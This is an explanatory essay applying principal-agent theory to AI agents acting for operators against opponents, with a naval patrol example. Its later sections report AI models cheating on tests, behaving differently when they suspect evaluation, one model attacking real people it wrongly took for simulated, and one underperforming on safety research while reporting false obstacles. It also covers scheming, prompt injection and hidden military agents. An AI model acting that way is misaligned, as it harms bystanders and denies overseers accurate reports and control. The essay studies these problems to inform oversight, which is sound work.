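# Principal-agent problems when AI agents act for operators in contested settings

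## Operators, agents and opponents

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent may have different aims and usually has information the principal lacks. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s, with shareholders and company managers as a leading case. It now also applies when an armed force, a company or a government has an AI system act for it against an opponent, for example to watch a coast, defend a computer network or bargain in a crisis.

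### An owner and a manager

The owner of a gold mine lives in a distant city and hires a manager to run it. The owner wants gold. The manager also wants the mine to do well, but likes short days and a comfortable office too. The owner sees only the monthly output, and so cannot tell whether a bad month came from a lazy manager or a poor seam.

A hidden type is a lasting trait of the agent, such as ability or honesty, that the principal cannot observe before delegating. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. A hidden action is what the agent does after delegation, when the principal sees only the result. The resulting problem is usually called moral hazard. Both names come from insurance, as Arrow (1984) explained in *The Economics of Agency*. People who know they are likely to die young buy more life insurance than others do (adverse selection), and a person with fire insurance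 has less reason to be careful with matches (moral hazard).

Arrow added that hidden action is a problem only where something besides the agent's action affects the result. If output depended on effort alone, the owner could infer the effort from the output. He also pointed out that an agent may learn things on the job. Because only the manager has seen the rock face, the owner could watch every decision and still not know whether it was right.

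Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, put numbers on a mine of this kind. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of the good find, and shirking gives one in three. The worker has no other job to go to, so an employer who pays a fixed wage sets it at zero. The worker then gains nothing by working hard, and shirks. The employer can expect

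1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

Now the employer offers a bonus of $100 for a good find and nothing otherwise. Hard work raises the worker's expected pay by a third of $100, about $33, so the worker will do it as long as the effort costs no more than that. The employer can expect

2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works, but it costs the employer money. Suppose the effort costs the worker exactly $33. An employer who could see the effort would pay $33 for hard work and keep about $1,467. An employer who cannot see it keeps about $33 less. That loss is an agency cost, which is what the principal loses because the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, including whatever the principal spends on monitoring.

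Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, watch over it less carefully than partners watch over their own. The formal theory dates from 1973, when Ross set out the problem in *The Economic Theory of Agency* in the form that economists still use. The agent chooses an act, and the payoff depends on the act and on chance. The principal decides in advance how the agent's fee will vary with the payoff, knowing that the agent will then do whatever serves the agent best. Ross observed that if the principal could tie the fee to the act itself, it could force any act it liked and the theory would lose much of its interest, but acts are hard to monitor. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) applied the idea to shareholders and managers and divided agency costs into three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on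 guarantees of good conduct (which they called bonding), and the residual loss that remains. They thought such costs arise at every level of every organisation.

### Two separate ingredients

In *The Theory of Incentives I*, a standard textbook treatment, Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue that an incentive problem arises only when the agent both has different goals from the principal and knows things the principal does not. If a manager is lazy but the owner can see everything, the owner can write a contract that pays for exactly the right work, and the laziness does no harm. If the manager and owner want the same thing but each knows things the other does not, they have a communication problem, which economists had already studied as the theory of teams and which a bonus cannot solve.

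LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines principal-agent problems more broadly. He argues that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a problem between people, because unequal information alone can lead a well-meaning agent to do what the principal does not want. For example, a devoted manager who doesn't know that the owner needs cash by June will keep digging a long tunnel that won't bring in money by then.

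The disagreement is partly about a label, since the textbook would classify the long tunnel as a team problem. But the wider usage is useful to anyone who has to deal with the result. A principal who sees only a bad outcome cannot tell at first whether conflicting aims or missing information caused it, and the remedies differ. Better incentives or a different agent may fix a conflict of aims, but they won't help if a manager never got the message.

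### From manager to AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to plan, so that it can choose and carry out actions. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) gives the example of a holiday in Italy, where an ordinary generative tool would suggest the best time to visit, while an agent would book the flights and hotel and adjust the itinerary.

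The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and directs the agent. It is the main principal, since its interests are at stake when the agent acts. The provider is the company that trains the model and sets limits on its use. Use of the term "principal" varies, and Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, counts itself, the operators who build on its interface, and end users as Claude's principals.

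The earlier definitions apply fairly easily to AI agents. An AI agent's hidden type includes how competent it is at the task and how readily it reports its own mistakes. Its hidden actions include the checks it skipped. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervisor may not see these things. The agent's context window, the limited stretch of text it works from, may contain material the supervisor never saw. Its parameters, the learned numbers that produce its behaviour, can be inspected in principle, but nobody can easily work out what they compute. And the supervisor may see only part of the agent's intermediate reasoning, or none.

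An operator can suffer an agency cost even if nobody knows whether the AI system has interests of its own. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a pattern in which a personal AI agent infers how wealthy its user is and recommends more expensive options to wealthier users, even when they have asked it not to. The paper does not assume that the agent has intentions. It treats the agent as a function from context and prices to recommendations, and compares the average price recommended to wealthy users with the average for poorer ones. A single user cannot make this comparison because they see only their own recommendations.

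### What an opponent adds

The textbook model has a principal, an agent, a contract, a court to enforce it, and chance, but no opponent. In the gold mine, for example, nobody is trying to make the owner fail. In a contested setting, an opponent acts against the operator and may interfere with the agent, its information or its communications. This changes the operator's position in three ways.

First, an opponent makes results a noisier measure of the agent's performance. In mining, the richness of a seam doesn't depend on who digs it, and good and bad luck tend to even out over enough months. An opponent, however, chooses when to act. If a company's network goes a month without a reported break-in, the defending agent may be excellent, the attackers may have been busy elsewhere, or they may already be inside, which is the worst outcome but looks the same as the best.

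The opponent can also interfere with what the agent sees or is told. It can deceive sensors, plant false instructions in a document that the agent will read, or attack the link between agent and operator. In a commentary for War on the Rocks, an American military cyber specialist warned that units whose agents depend on a vendor's remote servers rely on a chain that adversaries can "cut or corrupt". The same writer noted that a dispute like the one in 2026, when the US government ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models, could also disable an agent before any fighting began.

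Finally, the opponent responds to the agent itself. The opponent can probe the agent to learn what triggers an alarm and then stay just below that level, or it can offer bait. It may also become more cautious or more aggressive because of what it expects the agent to do. An enemy can study people's habits too, but an operator may run many copies of one model, and a weakness found in one copy is likely to be present in the others.

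Monitoring an agent in a contested setting carries risk as well as financial cost, because every report gives the enemy a chance to notice it. In October 2026, Biddle (2026) revealed in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* a US Army Cyber Command programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would find and "neutralize" an adversary's computer systems. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the plans call for agents that report back as little as possible, hide any transmission they have to make, and destroy themselves when the work is done. The operator would thus deliberately give up much of the evidence that could show whether the agent followed its instructions. If the agent's own records are destroyed with it, a later inquiry will have little evidence to examine.

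Some cases help to show where the definition applies.

A patrol drone over a front line clearly operates in a contested setting, because the enemy hides from its cameras, jams its radio and learns its routes. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine, has described adding AI to drones as part of a race in radio communications between Ukrainian and Russian forces. However, Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* also reports Bondar's view that drones needing little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise.

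A network-defence agent also faces this, even in peacetime. A US Army task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

The case of a negotiating agent is less clear-cut. The other side usually wants a deal, so its interests overlap with the operator's. But it still counts as an opponent, because it gains from misleading the agent about how much it would concede and from learning how much the agent would.

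A scheduling assistant does not normally work in a contested setting. Colleagues may prefer other meeting times or decline an invitation, but they are not working against the assistant's operator. The setting becomes contested if an outsider sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to forward the operator's files, even if the assistant's software is unchanged.

By late 2026 the American armed forces were making serious use of AI agents, though the best-documented uses were in staff work. An agent developed alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. During the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 applications in two weeks, and roughly half were still in use in the autumn, according to The Vanguard USA's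 *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relies on a single official's interview with DefenseScoop. Plans went well beyond staff work. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. It is not publicly known whether ECHOTRIBBLE has produced a working tool.

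### The watch over the strait

A naval commander might assign an AI agent to watch a strait that two states claim. The agent monitors radar, underwater microphones, cameras and the identity signals that ships broadcast, then reports what it finds and recommends what to do. The commander makes the decisions while the link to headquarters holds. If the link fails, the agent may move an uncrewed patrol vessel, hail an approaching ship and follow it at a distance, but everything else must wait for the commander. The agent has partial autonomy, meaning that it may take some actions alone but must refer others to its operator.

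The example is invented but plausible. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel that tracks submarines with sparse remote supervision, has recently moved from prototype to fleet control, according to the commentary in War on the Rocks. The test for a subordinate in that commentary, whether human or artificial, is whether it carries out the commander's intent when it can no longer reach the commander.

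The commander here is both the operator and the principal, but is also an agent of a government, which is consistent with Jensen and Meckling's account of agency. The provider is the company that trained the model. The opponent is the other state's navy, which can jam the link, broadcast false identities and send fishing boats across the line to test the response.

The agent's hidden type might be a tendency to take any unclear radar echo for a warship. Its hidden action might be reporting the echo without first checking it against the cameras. The sensors produce far too many readings for the staff to go through, so even a decision made in full view may be hard to judge. The agency cost includes the hours officers spend rechecking reports, the boats that slip past, and the harmless ships the patrol vessel follows needlessly.

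Suppose the link drops at two in the morning, and when it returns forty minutes later, the patrol vessel is three miles nearer the opposing coast. The agent reports that it moved because a fast boat without lights was heading for the channel, and that the boat turned away when the vessel approached. The boat may have been a raider, a smuggler or a decoy sent to draw the vessel out, or the agent may have misread a patch of rough water. Jamming or weather could have caused the outage. The commander has the vessel's position, the report and whatever part of the sensor log survived, and must decide before the next night whether the agent may keep its list of permitted steps.

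## Does agency theory apply to AI systems?

Economists built agency theory for people, who want money and free time and can quit. Rauba and colleagues argue that it also fits systems in which a supervisor, human or artificial, hands subtasks to AI agents and combines their answers. They say the theory's two standard conditions, private information and conflicting goals, are enough for it to apply. They use it to analyze scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals that its principal does not share. Scheming is hidden action if the agent is already secretly working against its principal, and hidden type if the agent behaves well until it has won trust and wider powers. In the second case, the closest equivalent to signing a contract is the model's release from the laboratory that built it.

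The theory's standard remedies require more than this. A bonus works only on an agent that behaves as if it had objectives and changes its behaviour when the rewards change. The full case for applying the theory to AI agents therefore has four premises: an AI agent behaves as if it had objectives, it holds information the operator lacks, its objectives can differ from the operator's, and its behaviour responds to incentives. The evidence for these premises is uneven and is weakest for the last.

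### Behaving as if it had objectives

Agency theory assumes only that a manager's choices look like those of someone pursuing an aim, whether or not the manager calculates anything. Behavioural economists have shown that people's choices often don't fit this assumption, and Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that there is no more reason to expect language models' choices to fit it. They answer that rationality is a deliberate simplification, and that it suits AI agents better than people because developers train these agents to optimise an objective.

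That answer is too quick. Training on an objective does not guarantee a system that pursues it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what AI models get wrong comes from steadily aiming at the wrong thing, and how much from inconsistency. They ran the same model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

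Bias here is the distance between the average result and the intended one, and variance measures how far single results scatter around that average. Suppose the commander in the strait wants the patrol vessel kept five miles from the line. One agent always keeps it at three miles. Its bias is two miles and its variance is zero, so its error, which is bias squared plus variance, is 4. Another agent keeps the vessel at three miles on half of all nights and at seven on the rest. Its bias is zero and its variance is 4, so its error is also 4. Only the first agent appears to be pursuing a different goal from the commander's.

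Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the forecast needs checking on current agents.

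When an operator has an opponent, it matters whether the AI agent's errors are consistent or erratic. An opponent can learn a consistent two-mile error and plan around it, though the operator can also measure and correct it. Erratic errors are harder for the opponent to learn and for the operator to correct. Combining several attempts reduced inconsistency in the experiments, but an operator can do this only while the agent is still planning, before a vessel has moved.

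Other evidence looks more orderly. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to choose between causing harm to preserve an assigned goal and refusing, which would sacrifice the goal. They had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the comparisons to place each on a scale. A simple sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices they had left out of the fitting. The model was more likely to choose the harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. One would expect this of a system that weighs two considerations, though they tested only one model, on short questions.

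Jaipersaud and Creager also show how a low rate of harmful acts can mislead. The rate is a product:

share of runs with a harmful act = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

An agent that acts harmfully in 10% of runs may reach a decision in every run and choose harm in a tenth of them, or it may reach a decision in only 20% of runs and choose harm in half of those. In the simulated office tasks, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that reached no decision. If a more capable successor to the second agent had the same leanings but reached a decision in every run, it would act harmfully in 50% of them.

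### Information the operator lacks

Few people doubt that an AI agent holds information its operator lacks. Rauba and colleagues address the objection that this is a technical problem that will disappear once a supervisor can observe everything its agents do. They reply that even full access to a model's internal states would not let anyone reliably infer its intent. They add that monitoring takes resources, and that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. The second argument is stronger because it would still hold after a breakthrough in interpreting models' internal states.

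Operators have one advantage over employers because they can copy an agent and run it again. Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times. A human manager couldn't be tested this way without remembering the earlier trials. The advantage shrinks in a contested setting, where the commander can replay the sensor log to a copy of the agent but can't observe how the fast boat would react to what the copy does.

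LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, goes further and argues that unequal information is central to every agency problem. Misaligned values are not sufficient for a problem, he argues, because a fully informed principal can contract for the right conduct, a point he takes from Laffont and Martimort. He uses a guessing game to show that misaligned values are not necessary either. Suppose the principal picks a number from one to ten and both parties win a prize if the agent guesses it. Their interests are identical, but the agent will still fail nine times in ten. Similarly, an agent in the strait that shares its principal's interests can be left guessing if its link is jammed.

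The claim about sufficiency is less secure. LaCroix himself notes that it is provable within the economic model but may not hold outside it. The claim also depends on a contract that works. An operator might know exactly how a model tends to behave and still be unable to change that tendency, because only the provider can retrain the model.

LaCroix's 2026 paper allows for this. He now describes misalignment along three axes: how well the stated objective captures the true one, how information is distributed, and whose interests count. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. He still applies the earlier claim to people, but holds that in AI a badly specified objective can create the problem by itself.

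### Where a conflicting objective comes from

Managers have their own interests, but designers choose an AI system's purpose, so the system and its designers appear to share a goal. LaCroix agrees that an artificial agent has no inherent values, but argues that conflict arises because designers cannot specify an objective completely and correctly.

Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely write complete ones. Drafters cannot foresee everything, and foreseeing more takes time and money. A court may be unable to verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers who write a reward for an AI system face much the same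 limits. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled through the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

People cope with incomplete contracts by filling the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for every box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot trained in an empty room with a reward for moving boxes has no such reasons and knocks the vase over. Adding a penalty for broken vases would not help for long, since the boxes might hold urgent medical supplies that matter more than the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to consult a community's norms, because nobody can write them all down in advance. Until systems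 can do this, they regard even ordinary ones as "weakly strategic", meaning that a system can do well by its stated reward at the expense of what people wanted, without any plan to resist them.

They also borrow a warning about rewarding what is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, and may do better with a flat salary. In the strait, a reward for every intruder detected would be easy to calculate, but it would favour an agent that treats fishing boats as intruders.

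This argument predates today's language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing. An agent built on one would probably steer around the vase, but it is doubtful that it would fill less familiar gaps as a person would. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model hardly differed. A laboratory task is very different from a naval patrol, but a fleet of agents that all fill a gap in the same odd way would be easier to exploit than a fleet of officers. Opponents may also share fewer norms to begin with.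 For example, two navies in a disputed strait disagree partly about what counts as a provocation.

### Agency rents

An agency rent is what an agent gains from its private information, beyond the least it would accept for doing the job. In the gold mine example, the worker's bonus is worth about $67 on average, and the effort costs the worker only $33. The worker keeps the remaining $33 or so as rent, which the employer loses because it can't see the effort.

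Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when the principal can choose among many similar agents. AI could raise or lower them, since AI agents are taking on harder tasks but are also easy to copy.

The economist Robin Hanson used this body of work to challenge the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that AI systems might gradually come to dominate the future at human expense. Hanson took the warning to imply enormous agency rents, which economists' models do not usually produce. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough for AI systems to accumulate influence, and that the serious harm would come later, from people's shrinking share of influence or from open conflict. Agency models cover what an agent gains from a job but not how it later uses those gains.

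Most agency models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot show whether an agent will find a harmful one that nobody had thought of. Very few include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and most assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Conclusions from one model also often fail to hold in another. The modest rents in published models are therefore poor evidence that AI is safe, though they are not evidence of danger either.

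An AI agent may earn no rent at all, because it may have no way to carry gains forward if the operator shuts it down after each task. The operator can still lose, as when the patrol vessel burns fuel following a harmless trawler for three hours and nobody profits. If anyone does profit from hidden action, it may be the provider, which often charges by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, notes that such pricing creates a moral hazard over which model the provider runs, and that researchers have designed contracts to remove it. Agency theory applies here with little adjustment, because the provider is a company that wants to make money.

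### Can rewards move an agent that earns no wage?

Phelps and Ranson ran principal-agent games with language models in 2023. Those models are long obsolete, and experiments from 2026 give a clearer picture.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Offering the models pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy, but money may be the wrong reward to offer a language model.

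Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they did seem to prefer. To identify these preferences, they had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another, and worked out a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know what was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

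The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to perform well. Attaching a harmful cause to the prize made the work worse. So a model can rank outcomes as coherently as an agent with preferences and yet not work for those outcomes as an employee works for a wage. This also weakens the premise about objectives, because preferences that a model shows only when asked are a poor guide to how it will act.

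Su argues that talk of a bonus was never a real incentive. A real one must be a quantity that the operator sets and the agent can observe, must depend on a verified result, and must change what the agent can do or gain. A larger computing budget or wider permissions could qualify. Su measures the strength of such a lever by its elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in return on investment ÷ percentage change in the lever,

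with every other lever fixed. Return on investment is the value of the completed tasks divided by the cost of doing them. In Su's simulation of a personal assistant, cutting the agent's authority level by 73% cut the return by 75%, an elasticity of about 1. Raising the bonus by half raised the return by only 1.7%, an elasticity of about 0.04 and statistically no different from zero. These figures describe a simulated agent whose response to pay Su wrote into the program. They cannot show how a real one would respond.

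Su also tried two real models on 60 office tasks, each under four conditions. In half of the 240 runs, the prompt said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, in half of the runs, Su's software sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget and allowed a second attempt after any failure. Without these extra resources, the success rate was 90% with the neutral prompt and 87% with the incentive prompt, a difference well within chance. With the neutral prompt, the extra resources raised the success rate from 90% to 100%. The whole gain came from calendar scheduling, where success rose from 60% to 100%, and the cost rose nearly fivefold.

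That finding is useful, but it concerns ability, since a stronger model with a second try will do better whether or not anything has motivated it. The experiment with real models never tested the kind of incentive that Su proposes, because the extra resources did not depend on how well the agent had done on earlier tasks.

Some agents do respond when the payoff is part of the task itself. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an agent can either answer an easy question for 0.35 points or pay a fee to uncover a hazard facing its partner. In one version, uncovering the hazard earns the team one point, of which the agent keeps a share. With a fee of 0.10, helping pays for the agent only if

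share − 0.10 > 0.35,

that is, if its share exceeds 0.45. The team as a whole gains from the help at any share. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98% of the cases in which helping cost it points.

The points defined Sol's task, and Sol pursued the objective the game had given it. This looks like a worker's response to a bonus, but Sol has no use for the points outside the game. When a prompt sets some other task and also promises money, the promise is only another sentence in the prompt and does not define the task.

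Optimisation has a much stronger effect. Malenfant also had the model Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly revise its own instructions to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to uncover hazards. Its new instructions relied on a regularity in the game: the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Removing this regularity cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. In a contested setting, an opponent would look for this kind of regularity.

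These results bear on the last objection Rauba and colleagues answer, which is that the theory is useless because nobody can design working mechanisms for AI. They reply that a principal can either restrict the possible outcomes or reward the actions it wants. Restriction looks more promising for an operator, because software can enforce the withdrawal of a permission whatever the agent's objectives are, while rewards take effect mainly in training, which the provider usually controls. An operator who cannot retrain the model can still choose the model and set its instructions, permissions and resources.

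### Different aims, misread orders and lack of ability

The patrol vessel ended its night three miles nearer the opposing coast. If it should not have gone that far, headquarters cannot tell which of three explanations is correct. The agent may have prioritised chasing contacts over avoiding provocation. It may have read permission to follow a ship as permission to follow it anywhere. Or it may have understood its orders and had the right priorities, but misjudged the current.

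Comprehension questions can help rule out the possibility that a model misread the payoffs. Malenfant checked whether the models understood which choice would earn them more points, and Fable 5 answered correctly every time but still chose to help its partner. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. Many people would approve, but a principal who wanted the agent to maximise its own points would have found it pursuing a different goal.

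An operator can test whether an agent failed for lack of ability by making the task easier or the agent stronger. Su's scheduling failures vanished with more resources, which suggests that lack of ability caused them. A stronger model may also have different dispositions, a problem that varying the task avoids. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, as one would expect from limited ability, while rotating or mirroring a maze made no difference.

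Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in a maze that had no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The agent may have misunderstood what the key was for, been distracted by it, or learned in training to value keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, and that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. They combine behavioural tests with readings of the model's internal activity, from which they could partly recover where the model placed itself and the goal. They also warn that a system with the wrong goals might fail a test on purpose, so failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability.

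These faults need different remedies. Clearer orders fix a misreading and a better model fixes a lack of ability, but greater ability makes an agent with the wrong objective more dangerous. The other navy can also make a sound agent appear to have any of these faults. Slipping a false order into its messages makes it look as if it has a different objective, and blinding its camera makes it look incompetent. A commander who responds by replacing the agent may discard a sound one and leave the replacement open to the same trick.

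## Judging an agent from tests and from results

An operator has two kinds of evidence about an AI agent, and an opponent makes both harder to interpret. Tests before deployment show how the agent behaves in conditions a tester chose, and results show what happened after the operator deployed it. In agency theory, a test screens for a hidden type, while a result gives evidence of hidden action and, over enough missions, of type as well.

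### Tests as screening

Screening means setting a task that different types of agent will do differently, so that their performance separates them. An employer who cannot see ability, for example, sets an exam. The value of a pass depends on how much more often good candidates pass than bad ones. Suppose that one AI agent in five is careless, and that 95% of careful agents pass a certain test but only 30% of careless ones do. The share of careless agents among those that pass is then

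(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

A second, independent test with the same pass rates would cut the share to about 2%. If careless agents passed as often as careful ones, the share would stay at 20% no matter how many times the operator repeated the test.

An operator also learns less from a passed test when conditions in the field differ from those in the test. Suppose the patrol agent in the strait recognises small boats 99% of the time on clear nights and 60% of the time in heavy rain. If a tenth of the test scenarios include rain, its overall score is about 95%. That score is a fair forecast as long as boats come and go regardless of the weather. But the opposing navy can wait for rain before sending its boats, and the agent would then recognise only 60% of them.

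Sometimes an agent passes a test without having the ability being tested, because a model that exploits a flaw in the task can appear to have solved it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests.

### When the agent suspects a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is testing them. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that AI models may do the same, either hiding an ability or appearing better aligned than they are. In the example above, suppose a careless agent recognises half of all tests and behaves carefully in those. Its pass rate rises from 30% to 62.5%, and the share of passing agents that are careless roughly doubles, to 14%.

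Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). The finding is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure appears in a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research had already seen so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

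A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An operator who doesn't know that cannot correct the score. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic says in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so the true rate may also be higher.

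AI models can behave worse when they suspect a test, as OpenAI found in at least one case. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Much depended on what a model thought was being tested. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly identified the subject as respecting warnings, but in 23% when they mistook it for resisting malicious instructions. Fixed tests remain useful for comparing models, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) pairs them with monitoring in training and use, and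 with adversarial audits.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad conduct in a test seriously even when the model appears to believe that nothing in it is real. In contested settings, an opponent might also plant details that make a live operation look like an exercise.

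XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Repeating a test that the models recognise would not show which explanation is right.

Testing an agent on matched tasks can reveal problems that a single score would miss. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it coding tasks that differed only in whether they were framed as safety research or capabilities research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under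 the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Neither score would have looked suspicious alone, and OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers had no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. An operator could use the same method without knowing the agent's motive, for example by giving a patrol agent the same radar track labelled once as an exercise and once as live.

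### What a failure reveals

Results come from the real setting, but they mix the agent's conduct with luck and the opponent's efforts. Suppose that a careful agent succeeds on 90% of missions and a careless one on 50%, and that the operator begins with a 20% chance that the agent is careless. After one failure that chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

Now add an opponent who independently stops half of all otherwise successful missions. The careful agent's success rate falls to 45% and the careless agent's to 25%, so they fail 55% and 75% of the time. After one failure the chance of carelessness is only

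(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 25%.

A run of failures is easier to follow with odds. The operator starts with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, that the agent is careless. Each failure multiplies the odds by the careless agent's failure rate divided by the careful agent's. That ratio is 5 without the opponent and about 1.36 with it. A 95% chance that the agent is careless corresponds to odds of 19.

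| Failures in a row | Chance of carelessness, no opponent | Chance of carelessness, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 39% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Fourteen straight failures would be unusual even for a careless agent. An operator who counts successes as well as failures would need about ten missions on average to become 95% sure that a careless agent is careless if no opponent is present, and about fifty if one is. During those fifty missions, the opponent may change its methods and the provider may replace the model, which would make the early results out of date.

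An opponent makes successes rarer, but each success is still equally strong evidence that the agent is careful. A careful agent is 1.8 times as likely to succeed as a careless one with or without the opponent, so one success lowers the chance of carelessness to 12% in both cases.

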